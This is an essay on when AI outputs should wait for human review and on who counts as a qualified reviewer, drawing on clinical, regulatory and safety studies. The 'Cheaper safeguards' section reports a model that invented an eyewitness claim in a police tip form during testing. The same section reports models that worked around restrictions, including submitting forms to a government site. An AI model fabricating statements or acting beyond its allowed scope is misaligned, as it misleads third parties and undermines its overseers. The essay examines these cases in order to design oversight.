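The economists' result depends on how the information arrives. Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher had assumed "independent learning", in which the planner finds out what the land is worth as time passes, whether or not anyone builds on it. But waiting reveals nothing about a draft in a queue unless the doctor reads it. A clinic that holds drafts for a day and then sends them unread (the third row of the table) does worse than one with no queue. Some information also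 comes only from releasing outputs. A clinic can't discover that patients misread the model's phrase "half a tablet a day" until some of them have received it.

### Precaution and its risks

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied this reasoning to regulation in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He proposed that when regulators face a possibly irreversible harm and don't yet know how likely or how large it is, they should pay something to keep the option of preventing it later. How much they should pay depends on what they could lose and how much they can expect to learn.

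Sunstein was also a leading critic of stronger versions of the precautionary principle, which call for action against a danger before anyone has proved it. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that precautions create risks too, so a rule against every risky step would also forbid the precautions. Either choice in a decision can cause irreversible losses. If a regulator keeps a new drug off the market, people who would have benefited from it may die waiting.

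Noah Sachs, another legal scholar, answered this criticism in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011). Sachs defended a rule that requires whoever creates a serious risk to show that the activity is safe enough. Sachs argued that this rule need not paralyse anyone because it sets a starting presumption that evidence can overturn. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower kind of precaution in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Gardiner argued that people should plan for the worst outcome when they have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and could not accept the worst that might happen.

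A review gate works much like Sachs's presumption, since the clinic treats each draft as unsafe until a doctor approves it. But Sunstein's point about risks on both sides still applies, because a patient can come to harm while her reply waits for review. Gardiner's conditions rarely fit a clinic, because it can estimate the model's error rate from past drafts and its patients have a good deal to lose by getting no answer. The conditions fit better when a company deploys a new agent on systems where nobody has tested it.

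### When the delay does the damage

In a stroke caused by a blocked artery, brain tissue dies while the patient waits for treatment. Jeffrey Saver, a neurologist, estimated in *Time Is Brain, Quantified* (2006) that a typical patient with a large blocked artery loses 1.9 million neurons a minute. At that rate, a patient who waited ten minutes for a specialist's approval would lose about 19 million neurons, which no later treatment restores.

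Releasing everything at once is no better, because clot-dissolving drugs can cause fatal bleeding. A hospital can avoid the dilemma by handling the outputs differently. If software that reads brain scans detects a possible blockage, it can page the stroke team immediately while a radiologist looks at the scan. At worst, a false page causes an unnecessary trip across the hospital. The hospital holds the recommendation to give the drug until a doctor, who is already on the way, has reviewed it. So the premise about delay can fail for one output and hold for another, even for the same patient within the same ten minutes.

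In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI announced that parents could link their ChatGPT accounts to their teenagers' accounts. If its software detects possible signs that a teenager is thinking about self-harm, a small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. If the team finds signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless they have opted out.

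False alerts and missed or late ones can both do irreversible harm. A false alert exposes a teenager's private thoughts to a parent, who can't unlearn them, and the teenager may stop confiding in anyone. If an alert is missed or late, the teenager may die. OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes send alerts when there was no real danger, and judged this better than staying silent.

The company gave no time limit for the review in that announcement. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death* reported that parents could expect alerts hours after the software flagged a conversation. That is a long time in a crisis. *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage, "Treat us like adults"* quoted a letter stressing that the most acute suicidal crises typically pass within 24 to 48 hours, and that human connection during that time can prevent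 deaths.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a similar feature for adults, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). An adult can nominate someone for the company to notify if a conversation about self-harm raises a serious safety concern. Trained people review every notification before it goes out, and the company strives to do this "in under one hour". OpenAI stated that goal for trusted contacts, and parents' alerts may not meet it.

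A one-hour wait takes up 2% to 4% of a crisis that lasts one or two days, while a six-hour wait takes up 12.5% to 25%. A one-hour target looks reasonable by this measure, but the average length of a crisis is a poor guide to when the danger peaks, since someone who already has the means to hand may act in the first twenty minutes.

OpenAI reduces the harm that waiting for human review could cause by delaying only the notification to the user's trusted contact. ChatGPT immediately tells an adult user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to reach out to that person first, and suggests ways to start the conversation. It also continues to point users towards crisis lines and emergency services where appropriate. The notification gives only the general reason for concern and leaves out the transcript, which limits the damage if the reviewers are wrong.

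OpenAI could also have its software notify the parent automatically if no reviewer has opened the case within an hour. The clinic's queue has to hold a draft until the doctor releases it, because silence is usually safer than bad advice, but silence may be more dangerous when the alert is about a possible suicide. Automatic notification would send some families false alarms, and a few teenagers might be in danger from the parent who is notified. But if OpenAI really prefers false alarms to silence, it should be uneasy about a backlog that keeps parents from being told.

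### Cheaper safeguards

The premise that nothing cheaper works as well is the weakest of the four. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, had a police tip form, and the model filled it in on 18 July 2026. A reviewer would have stopped this, but so would several simpler measures.

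Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model had seen nobody, and the site contained no description to match. Anthropic's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and making "destructive" submissions. They did not generally ban sending forms, so the model had to judge which submissions were destructive.

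The harm turned out to be small. The police told reporters that the tip was marked as spam and never reached them (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic had no control over that. If a detective had believed the tip, the police might have questioned an innocent person or told a grieving family that they had a new witness. An apology from Anthropic could not have undone the questioning or the family's false hope.

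Checking after release did little to help. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company took another nine days to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable".

Any adult who read the tip before it was sent would have known it was false, since a language model can't have been standing in a Philadelphia street. But Anthropic could also have prevented the mistake without a reviewer, by blocking the model from submitting forms on live sites or by running the test on copies of web pages. It responded similarly, turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. Nobody needed the model to send forms to real websites, so blocking them had little downside.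 The case is good evidence that a model's mistakes can reach people who never agreed to deal with it, but weak evidence that human review before release is the best way to stop them.

Instructing the model is even easier, but it is a poor substitute for blocking the action. Fortune reported that in another of the cases Anthropic disclosed, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task.

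Companies can't block outputs that they need, but they can make errors in them less permanent, for example by adding an undo window. An email program can wait thirty seconds after an agent presses "send", and a bank can hold a large transfer until the next morning. This works if somebody is likely to notice the error in that time. An account holder who gets a text message about a $9,000 transfer probably will. But if nobody looks at an agent's email during the thirty seconds, the delay doesn't help the customer who receives it.

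People who supervise agents often rely on being able to interrupt them. Newer users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic concluded that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters, and doesn't require approving every action. That is reasonable for changes to code, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version. But a user has to stop an email or a court filing before the agent sends it, and a user who can't predict when that will happen is better off requiring the agent to get approval before sending.

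Staged release protects against errors that repeat. Suppose a benefits office wants a model to write to 100,000 people about a rule change. It could send 500 letters, wait two weeks for complaints, and then send the rest. If the model has misstated a deadline, only 500 people receive the wrong date. Hanemann's point leaves room for this kind of learning, where the information comes from acting on a small scale. Those 500 still bear the harm, so the office should be able to extend the deadline for them. Staging also does not help with the dizzy patient's second drug, because that error occurs once, in her reply.

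A spending limit keeps the worst possible loss to an amount the company can absorb. An office agent limited to $200 per purchase and $1,000 per day can't lose more than $1,000 before somebody looks at the accounts. The limit has to cover the daily total, or the agent could split one bad purchase into ten small ones. For most office purchases, a limit is better than review because a qualified buyer's time would soon cost more than the mistakes. A complete ban, such as OpenAI's 2025 ban on automating investment trades with ChatGPT agent, prevents more harm but also blocks useful transactions.

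These measures work when the harm is financial, when the error repeats, or when somebody will notice it in time. They are weakest for advice and decisions that depend on one person's circumstances. No numerical limit separates a safe reply to the dizzy patient from a dangerous one, and she may take the half tablet before anyone withdraws the message. It is hard to see what would replace a person who reads her record before such a reply is sent.

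### Limits on physical equipment

Anthropic requires a qualified person who can watch physical equipment and stop it, along with operating limits that don't depend on the model's output. It doesn't require a person to approve each command, even though the equipment can maim or kill. The rule covers moving vehicles and robots near people, machinery that could crush or strike someone, hazardous energy and materials, devices that act on the body, safety systems such as fire alarms, and industrial processes. Household devices are exempt if they stay within the manufacturer's safety limits and could cause nothing worse than discomfort or inconvenience.

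Requiring a person to approve every command would be impractical for much of this equipment. A robot arm may receive dozens of commands a second, so the reviewer would either stop the work or approve them without looking. The stop button can also work too late. An arm moving at one metre per second travels half a metre in the half-second that an alert watcher might need to react, which is far enough to break someone's wrist. The independent limits matter more in that half-second. If the arm's own controller caps its force at a level that can't break bone, no command from the model can exceed that cap, whether the model made a mistake or an attacker tricked it into sending the command.

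Suppose a model controls a pump that feeds a painkiller into a patient's vein, and the pump's hardware blocks any rate above 5 milligrams an hour. If the model mistakenly requests 50, the hardware blocks it. If the model requests 4 for a frail patient who can tolerate only 1, the pump delivers it and she may stop breathing. The fixed limit stops doses that would be dangerous for anybody, but not a dose that is dangerous only for her. A nurse might notice in time at the bedside, but might not while watching twenty pumps on a screen.

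Anthropic's policy is unclear about this pump. Its rule for equipment expressly covers devices that administer or adjust a drug, which suggests that a supervisor and an independent dose limit are enough. But the policy also lists adjusting a medication dose among the medical recommendations that a qualified person must review. A hospital that read the policy cautiously would have a clinician approve every change, which would defeat the purpose of a pump designed to respond within seconds. A more workable arrangement would have the clinician set a narrow dose range for each patient in advance and let the model adjust the pump only within that range.

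## Who is qualified to review, and what makes a review meaningful

A review is meaningful if the reviewer could realistically reach a different result from the model's. The reviewer needs competence in the field, a licence where the law requires one, authority to change the output, access to the evidence behind it, enough time, and freedom from pressure to approve. A review can fail if any one of these is missing. For example, a clinician can set a safe dose range for a frail patient's pain pump only if she knows the drug, has seen the patient's record and is allowed to reject what the model proposes.

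### Six conditions

A competent reviewer knows the field and how this particular tool tends to go wrong. Suppose the clinic's office manager, not a doctor, checks the draft to the dizzy patient. She reads it carefully, corrects the spelling of the drug and softens the tone. The record lists the second drug, but she doesn't know that it also lowers blood pressure, so she sends the wrong advice. A doctor can lack the other kind of knowledge. If the model has access only to this clinic's prescriptions and the doctor doesn't realise it, she may assume the patient takes no other drugs because the model mentions none.

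A reviewer can have the expertise to check an output without holding a licence. A law graduate who never qualified as a lawyer might spot every error in a chatbot's defence for a tenant facing eviction. But where the law reserves that work for lawyers, her approval doesn't make the advice lawful, and no professional body can discipline her if she gets it wrong. Anthropic asks for a licence only where the law requires one for the underlying activity, so a manager who reviews a model's changes to staff shifts doesn't need one.

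A reviewer may lack authority even when her job title suggests she has it. An insurance reviewer may believe that a claim deserves payment, but she can't approve it if her software lets her edit only the wording of the refusal letter. An article in the National Law Review predicted that California's rule on authority would push reviewing towards relatively "high-up" staff. That could weaken the other conditions, since a director usually has less time than a claims handler and knows less about storm damage. The insurer would do better to let an experienced claims handler overturn refusals.

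A reviewer who can't see the evidence can check only whether an output is internally consistent. Suppose a lender's model recommends refusing a loan because of "irregular income". The applicant's payslips would show that the gap in income was five months of maternity leave, but the review screen doesn't include them. The stated reason fits the recommendation, so the reviewer approves the refusal.

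Reviewers often run short of time before anything else. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, examined how employers use recruitment software that scores candidates. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers thought the software only supported their managers' decisions, but the evidence indicated that in practice it was making them. In the ICO's case study, a manager can see every candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. Her training taught her to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them, even though they most need someone to question their scores. The ICO counts those rejections as fully automated, although a person clicked the button.

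A reviewer may see an error and approve the output anyway. Imagine an insurer that ranks reviewers by the number of cases they close. Approving the system's refusal of a claim takes one click, while overturning it takes a written justification and a meeting with a supervisor. A reviewer with forty cases left will overturn only the worst refusals. The ICO stressed that reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019).

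The ICO also wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition is needed because, if a model is right 98% of the time, a reviewer who almost always agrees with it may be excellent or may be approving outputs unread. The ICO's *Human review*, a guide to checking AI systems, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information. For example, the clinic could add twenty wrong drafts to a month's queue and block them from reaching patients. A doctor who approved fifteen of them would have trouble showing that she reads drafts before signing them. The ICO also recommends logging overrides and the reasons for them, and having a way to reverse a "rogue" reviewer's decisions, because a reviewer can also replace a sound output with a bad one.

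### Four definitions of adequate review

Anthropic's policy, California's privacy regulations, the ICO's guidance and the EU's AI Act all describe what the human reviewer must be able to do, but the consequences of falling short differ. Under Anthropic's policy, an organisation may not use a high-risk recommendation without a meaningful review, apart from the exceptions for favourable decisions. In California and the UK, a company without adequate human involvement can often still go ahead, but it must follow the rules for automated decisions, which give people extra rights. Article 14 of the AI Act, which doesn't apply yet, is mainly a design requirement for companies that build high-risk systems.

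Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* quotes California's three-part definition. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, analyse that output together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, lists five criteria for meaningful review. The reviewer should assess the decision when doing so can still affect the outcome, be able to influence it, have discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. The ICO expects such a review for every decision about a person. It rejects occasional spot checks because unchecked decisions remain automated.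 Designing the system doesn't count as review either, because that happens long before anyone applies for a job or a loan. Organisations should keep a record of how the human took part.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires builders to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, so it may be enough for someone to monitor the system and intervene when needed. Its strictest rule is that, with some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it when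 a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features.

| Condition | Anthropic | California | ICO | EU, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the field | Training or experience in it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned separately | Not mentioned |
| Knowledge of the tool | Not mentioned | How to interpret and use its output | Its logic, outputs, limits and risks | Its capacities, limits and output |
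| Licence | Where the law requires one | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Authority | To change the recommendation | To make or change the decision | To alter the decision | To override the output or stop the system |
| Evidence | Not mentioned | Output and other relevant information | Relevant data and factors | Not mentioned |
| Time | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Manageable caseload (in *Human review*) | Not mentioned |
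| Independence | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Independent reviewers (in *Human review*) | Awareness of automation bias |

All four require the reviewer to have authority, but they differ on what the reviewer must know. A loan officer with twenty years' experience who doesn't know what the model's risk score measures is qualified under Anthropic's definition, which asks for training or experience in the field. She fails California's test because she can't interpret the output, and she probably fails the ICO's too. An analyst who helped build the score but has never assessed a borrower understands the output well enough for California, but Anthropic wouldn't regard him as qualified. A lender that uses Claude in California needs a reviewer who understands both lending and the score. If it doesn't have one, teaching the loan officer how the score works is probably easier than teaching the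 analyst to assess borrowers.

Anthropic doesn't define "meaningfully", so the word could be read to include requirements on time and evidence. A deployer that wants certainty could use the ICO's criteria, which are the most detailed of the four.

California's definition has drawn criticism because it also determines which companies fall outside the state's rules on automated decisions. An earlier draft covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, while the final text covers only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" one. The California Privacy Protection Agency explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that it wanted to focus on a higher-risk use, simplify compliance and bring the rules closer to those of other jurisdictions. The Greenlining Institute objected in its *Greenlining Comment to the CPPA Re Rulemaking*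 (2025) that the change treats any process with "the bare minimum of human involvement" as free from risk. Others complained that the new definition was still too broad, and the agency rejected that objection too in its *FSOR Appendix B*.

The Greenlining Institute is right that the change leaves out many decisions in which software strongly influences the person deciding. But the final text requires more than a bare minimum, because someone who clicks "approve" without analysing anything doesn't meet the second part of the definition. The harder problem is proving that a reviewer did the analysis, since a rejected applicant can't see whether the reviewer opened her file, and the company has a reason to overstate how careful its reviewers are. The employers that the ICO examined also believed that their managers were making the decisions.

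### Google's g-AMIE study

A team at Google designed a review step for medical advice that gives the reviewer most of what these definitions require. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested g-AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients by text but may not give them a diagnosis or treatment advice. g-AMIE writes up the case for a physician, who decides what the patient is told.

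The team first interviewed ten outpatient physicians for an hour each. It asked them to imagine the AI as a trainee doctor checking in by text and gave them twenty minutes to design a screen for supervising it. All of them wanted the standard medical note, which separates the patient's account, the measurements, the assessment and the plan. They also wanted to read the conversation and edit the note.

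The finished screen shows the transcript, the note and a draft message to the patient side by side. Whenever she is free, the physician can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation with the patient. Vedadi and colleagues contrast this with Mo, a medical chatbot from the company Alan, which requires a doctor to rate each reply within fifteen minutes and so works only while enough doctors are available.

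The researchers then ran a trial with 60 invented cases. Actors played each patient once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians could not give advice, and they wrote the same kind of note and message. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the results without knowing whether a clinician or g-AMIE had done the interview. The researchers told them to act as though they would be responsible for what happened to the patient. Another group of physicians rated everything before and after the reviewers' edits.

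The raters gave favourable marks for overall quality, including the reviewer's edits and decision, to 68% of the g-AMIE cases, compared with 35% for the early-career physicians and 43% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Reviewers approved g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93% of cases. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken physicians in an earlier study. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the human clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were wordier.

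The results of the editing were less encouraging. According to the raters, the reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Their edits improved the diagnoses in 12 cases for the early-career physicians and 10 for the other group of clinicians. The raters also thought the reviewers had failed to edit g-AMIE's message appropriately in 43% of cases. But the reviewers consistently corrected invented or misremembered details, and their edits generally improved the advice on follow-up.

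One possible explanation is that reviewers could check details against the transcript but had no similar way to check a diagnosis. g-AMIE's diagnoses also left less room for improvement, since its first choice was correct in 82% of cases, compared with 53% and 63% for the two human groups. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that regression towards the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones, may explain some of the pattern. They also note that reviewers and raters may have pictured different settings. A physician who cut the reasoning behind a diagnosis to make a note easier to read could have lost marks from a rater who wanted that reasoning included.

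In interviews afterwards, seven of the reviewers described editing as mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, other doctors and the billing department at once. They could refuse a message, but they found two options too few. They also wanted to be able to phone the patient, order a blood test or send someone straight to emergency care.

Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's other limits. The actors followed scripts, all communication was by text, and neither the clinicians nor the reviewers had special training for an unfamiliar way of working. The comparison therefore probably understates how well the human clinicians perform. Google's parent company also funded the research. Even so, a deployer shouldn't assume that a well-designed screen and an experienced doctor will improve the outputs. It has to check by comparing drafts before and after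 review, as this team did.

### Hard cases

A doctor who signs 300 drafts an hour has twelve seconds for each. Reading at 240 words a minute, she can read about 48 words in that time, which isn't enough for most replies and leaves no time for the record. Even if she is a good doctor with full authority, she clearly fails the tests in California and the UK, and it is hard to see how Anthropic could call her review meaningful. Patients have sued insurers over reviews that allegedly took seconds.

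None of the four definitions sets a minimum number of minutes, perhaps because a reviewer could meet it by leaving a draft open without reading it. A clinic can instead time some careful reviews and calculate how many reviewers it needs. If a proper check takes four minutes, one doctor can do fifteen an hour, and 300 drafts an hour would require twenty doctors. Batches of identical texts are an exception. If the clinic sends the same flu jab reminder to 300 patients it selected by age, a doctor can read it once, because the model hasn't assessed any of those patients.

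Suppose a general practitioner receives a draft about changing the dose of an epilepsy drug during pregnancy. Her medical licence may well cover the question, but she may never have managed such a patient. Anthropic requires someone who can evaluate the output "in that field" without specifying whether the field is medicine or neurology. Neurology fits the rule's purpose better, since a reviewer who can't tell a safe dose from a dangerous one can't judge whether the advice is safe. She can still check that the draft matches the patient's record and ask a neurologist about the dose, so the review screen also needs a way to refer a draft to a specialist. Similarly, ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India that Vedadi and colleagues describe, passes questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer.

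Sometimes the only reviewer is the person who asked for the output. This works when a tax adviser has a model draft a client's return and then checks it, because the adviser has the training and can see the client's papers. It works badly when a shopkeeper has a model prepare her own return. She can refuse to sign, and the law will probably hold her responsible for what she files, but neither fact helps her notice that the model claimed a deduction she isn't entitled to. A software company that tells her to "review carefully before filing" gives her a qualified reviewer's responsibility without the knowledge. She can still confirm facts she knows better than any accountant, such as how many days she worked from home. A sensible product would ask her about those facts and send the deductions to a professional.

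Independence is also weaker when users review outputs they requested themselves. A landlord who asks a model to rank rental applicants and then approves the ranking has little reason to look for mistakes if she already preferred the applicant at the top, even if she has years of experience and full authority. Anthropic's definition doesn't require a second reviewer, but a larger landlord could reasonably have a colleague check a refusal that could leave a family without a home.

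All four definitions require the reviewer to be a person, so a second AI model doesn't qualify, but it can still do useful checking. In the g-AMIE system, a separate "guardrail agent" reads each message before the patient sees it and removes any individual medical advice, making up to three attempts at a rewrite. To test it, three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from older conversations, and the underlying model agreed with the resulting labels about 96% of the time. The students agreed with one another only about 80% of the time, so part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as advice. In the trial, g-AMIE kept to the ban on such advice in 90% of consultations, and the raters found no definite breach in the rest.

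That check is narrower than a doctor's, since a message can contain no advice and still get the patient's history wrong. Google built the guardrail agent and the interviewing agent on the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two copies of one model may make the same mistake about a drug. Using a different model would reduce that risk, unless both models had learned the same error from similar texts. A model also cannot hold a licence or be held accountable to a patient for its approval.

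Those are good reasons to keep a person responsible, but they don't show that a person always finds more errors than a second model. The edits in the g-AMIE trial made more diagnoses worse than better, and a second model can read the whole record in seconds without tiring. A clinic could have a second model mark the claims in a draft that conflict with the record, and leave the decision to the doctor. She may then start to check only the marked sentences, so the clinic's planted errors should include some that the second model missed.

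## How often expert reviewers catch AI errors

Whether expert review justifies the delay depends largely on what share of errors reviewers catch. In the worked example of the dizzy patient's draft, holding the draft for review gained 40 points over immediate release if the doctor caught every error. In the experiment most similar to that clinic, doctors caught only about a third of the wrong drafts. At that rate, holding the draft still helps, but the gain falls to about 7 points.

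Other experiments give better and worse results, partly because they measure different things. Some count the errors that remain after review, while others compare doctors given good advice with doctors given bad advice, or doctors who have an AI model with doctors who don't.

### Drafted replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. On average, the doctors missed the errors in 66.6% of these four drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. For each of the four, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the error, and only one doctor corrected all four.

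Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists errors that were not obscure: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Only five doctors noticed the last error.

Seven to nine of the 20 doctors (35% to 45%) sent each wrong draft unchanged. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four doctors per draft edited the text but left the error in. A clinic that counted edits as evidence of careful review would have given those doctors credit. The doctors' confidence was no better an indicator of careful review. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use, although all but one had just sent a patient a message containing an error.

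This was a small simulation with no real patient waiting, and doctors may take more care at work. Two reviews of the research suggest that they at least edit AI drafts heavily. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in real pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 real replies. Doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying, and they often kept the model's pleasantries while rewriting the substance. But neither finding gives a catch rate, because nobody knew how many of the drafts were wrong.

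### Wrong advice on a diagnosis

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

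Doctors offered sound advice scored 84.9% for their reasoning, while those offered advice with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the sound advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice. NEJM Clinician reported that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The 14-point gap is an average over all six cases, so if the flawed advice did not affect scores in the three cases without errors, it lowered them by about 28 points in the other three.

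A published reply objected that the trial shows the effect of bad information, not automation bias. A doctor who got the same wrong diagnosis from a respected colleague might have done just as badly. Separating the two effects would have required a group that received the same errors from a human. The trial also had no group working without recommendations, so part of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice in three cases rather than harm from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or ones with design limits.

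The objection is a good one about psychology, but the patient gets the wrong diagnosis whether doctors defer to machines in particular or simply believe plausible information. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. Warnings about machines should help if the problem is deference to machines, but doctors who simply believe plausible information need some way to tell which recommendations are wrong.

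Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether cues about an AI's reliability could reduce doctors' over-reliance on it in a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained inserted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, and for each case a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light, which the researchers derived from the ratings of three models from different families. The group with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

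The cues probably help, though the true gain could be very small. The trial can't separate the effect of the coloured light from that of the accuracy figure, because the same doctors saw both. The light also depends on the other models detecting the error, which may be easier when a researcher has inserted it than when it is a mistake that language models tend to share.

Radiologists also had trouble catching AI errors before anyone used chatbots for diagnosis. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%. Experience reduced the effect, but bad suggestions still misled very experienced readers in many cases.

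However, results with working software have been much better. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. The radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, with 44% less reading work and about the same rate of false alarms. A wrong suggestion can badly mislead a radiologist, but radiologists can still do better with the software overall if wrong suggestions are rare enough.

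### Reviews that removed errors

The best evidence that people can correct errors in machine-generated text comes from dictation. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues followed 217 medical notes from the raw output of speech recognition software to the version the doctor signed (*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, 2018). They compared each version with their own careful transcript of the recording, and counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note.

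| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw software output | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After a professional transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI note-taking, cites the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference. It does, but most of the improvement came from transcriptionists, who removed 91% of the serious errors. Doctors then removed about half of the rest. The transcriptionists' only job was to make the text match the dictation, and they saw errors in almost every note. The doctors saw notes that looked clean, usually about a day later. In one note, the software had left out the instruction to take oxycodone, an opioid, only as needed, and neither the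 transcriptionist nor the doctor corrected it.

Those doctors had dictated the notes themselves. Reviewing a model's diagnosis is harder because the doctor has to judge reasoning that isn't their own. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this harder task, in which nine general cardiologists assessed the records of 107 real patients who might have an inherited heart disease. For each patient, one cardiologist worked alone and another worked with AMIE, an experimental Google system from the same family as g-AMIE. Specialists who didn't know which assessments were aided found clinically significant errors in 24.3% of the unaided assessments and 13.1% of the aided ones. Important content was missing from 37.4% of the unaided assessments and 17.8% of the aided ones.

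The cardiologists also caught mistakes by AMIE. In one case, it reported abnormal muscle ridges in the heart that the imaging report never mentioned, and it withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. In another, it concluded that one of two measurements of heart function must be wrong. The cardiologist checked the chart, which gave dates AMIE had no access to, and found that both were right because the patient had been treated between the two scans.

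These cardiologists could see the original scans and the written reports, and could argue with the system, which is more than most review screens allow. But the trial compares doctors with and without AMIE, not AMIE's assessments before and after review, so it doesn't show how often reviewers caught its errors. The cardiologists reported that AMIE invented details that were likely significant in 6.5% of cases, but that figure excludes any inventions they missed.

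In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments in ordinary hospital work. The chatbot, PreA, interviewed patients at two hospitals in western China and wrote a report with a preliminary diagnosis for the specialist. The trial involved 2,069 patients and 111 specialists, who spent about 15 seconds on each report before seeing the patient. When the researchers tried to tell the notes of doctors who had received PreA's reports from those of doctors who hadn't, they did hardly better than chance. They took this as compelling evidence that the doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments.

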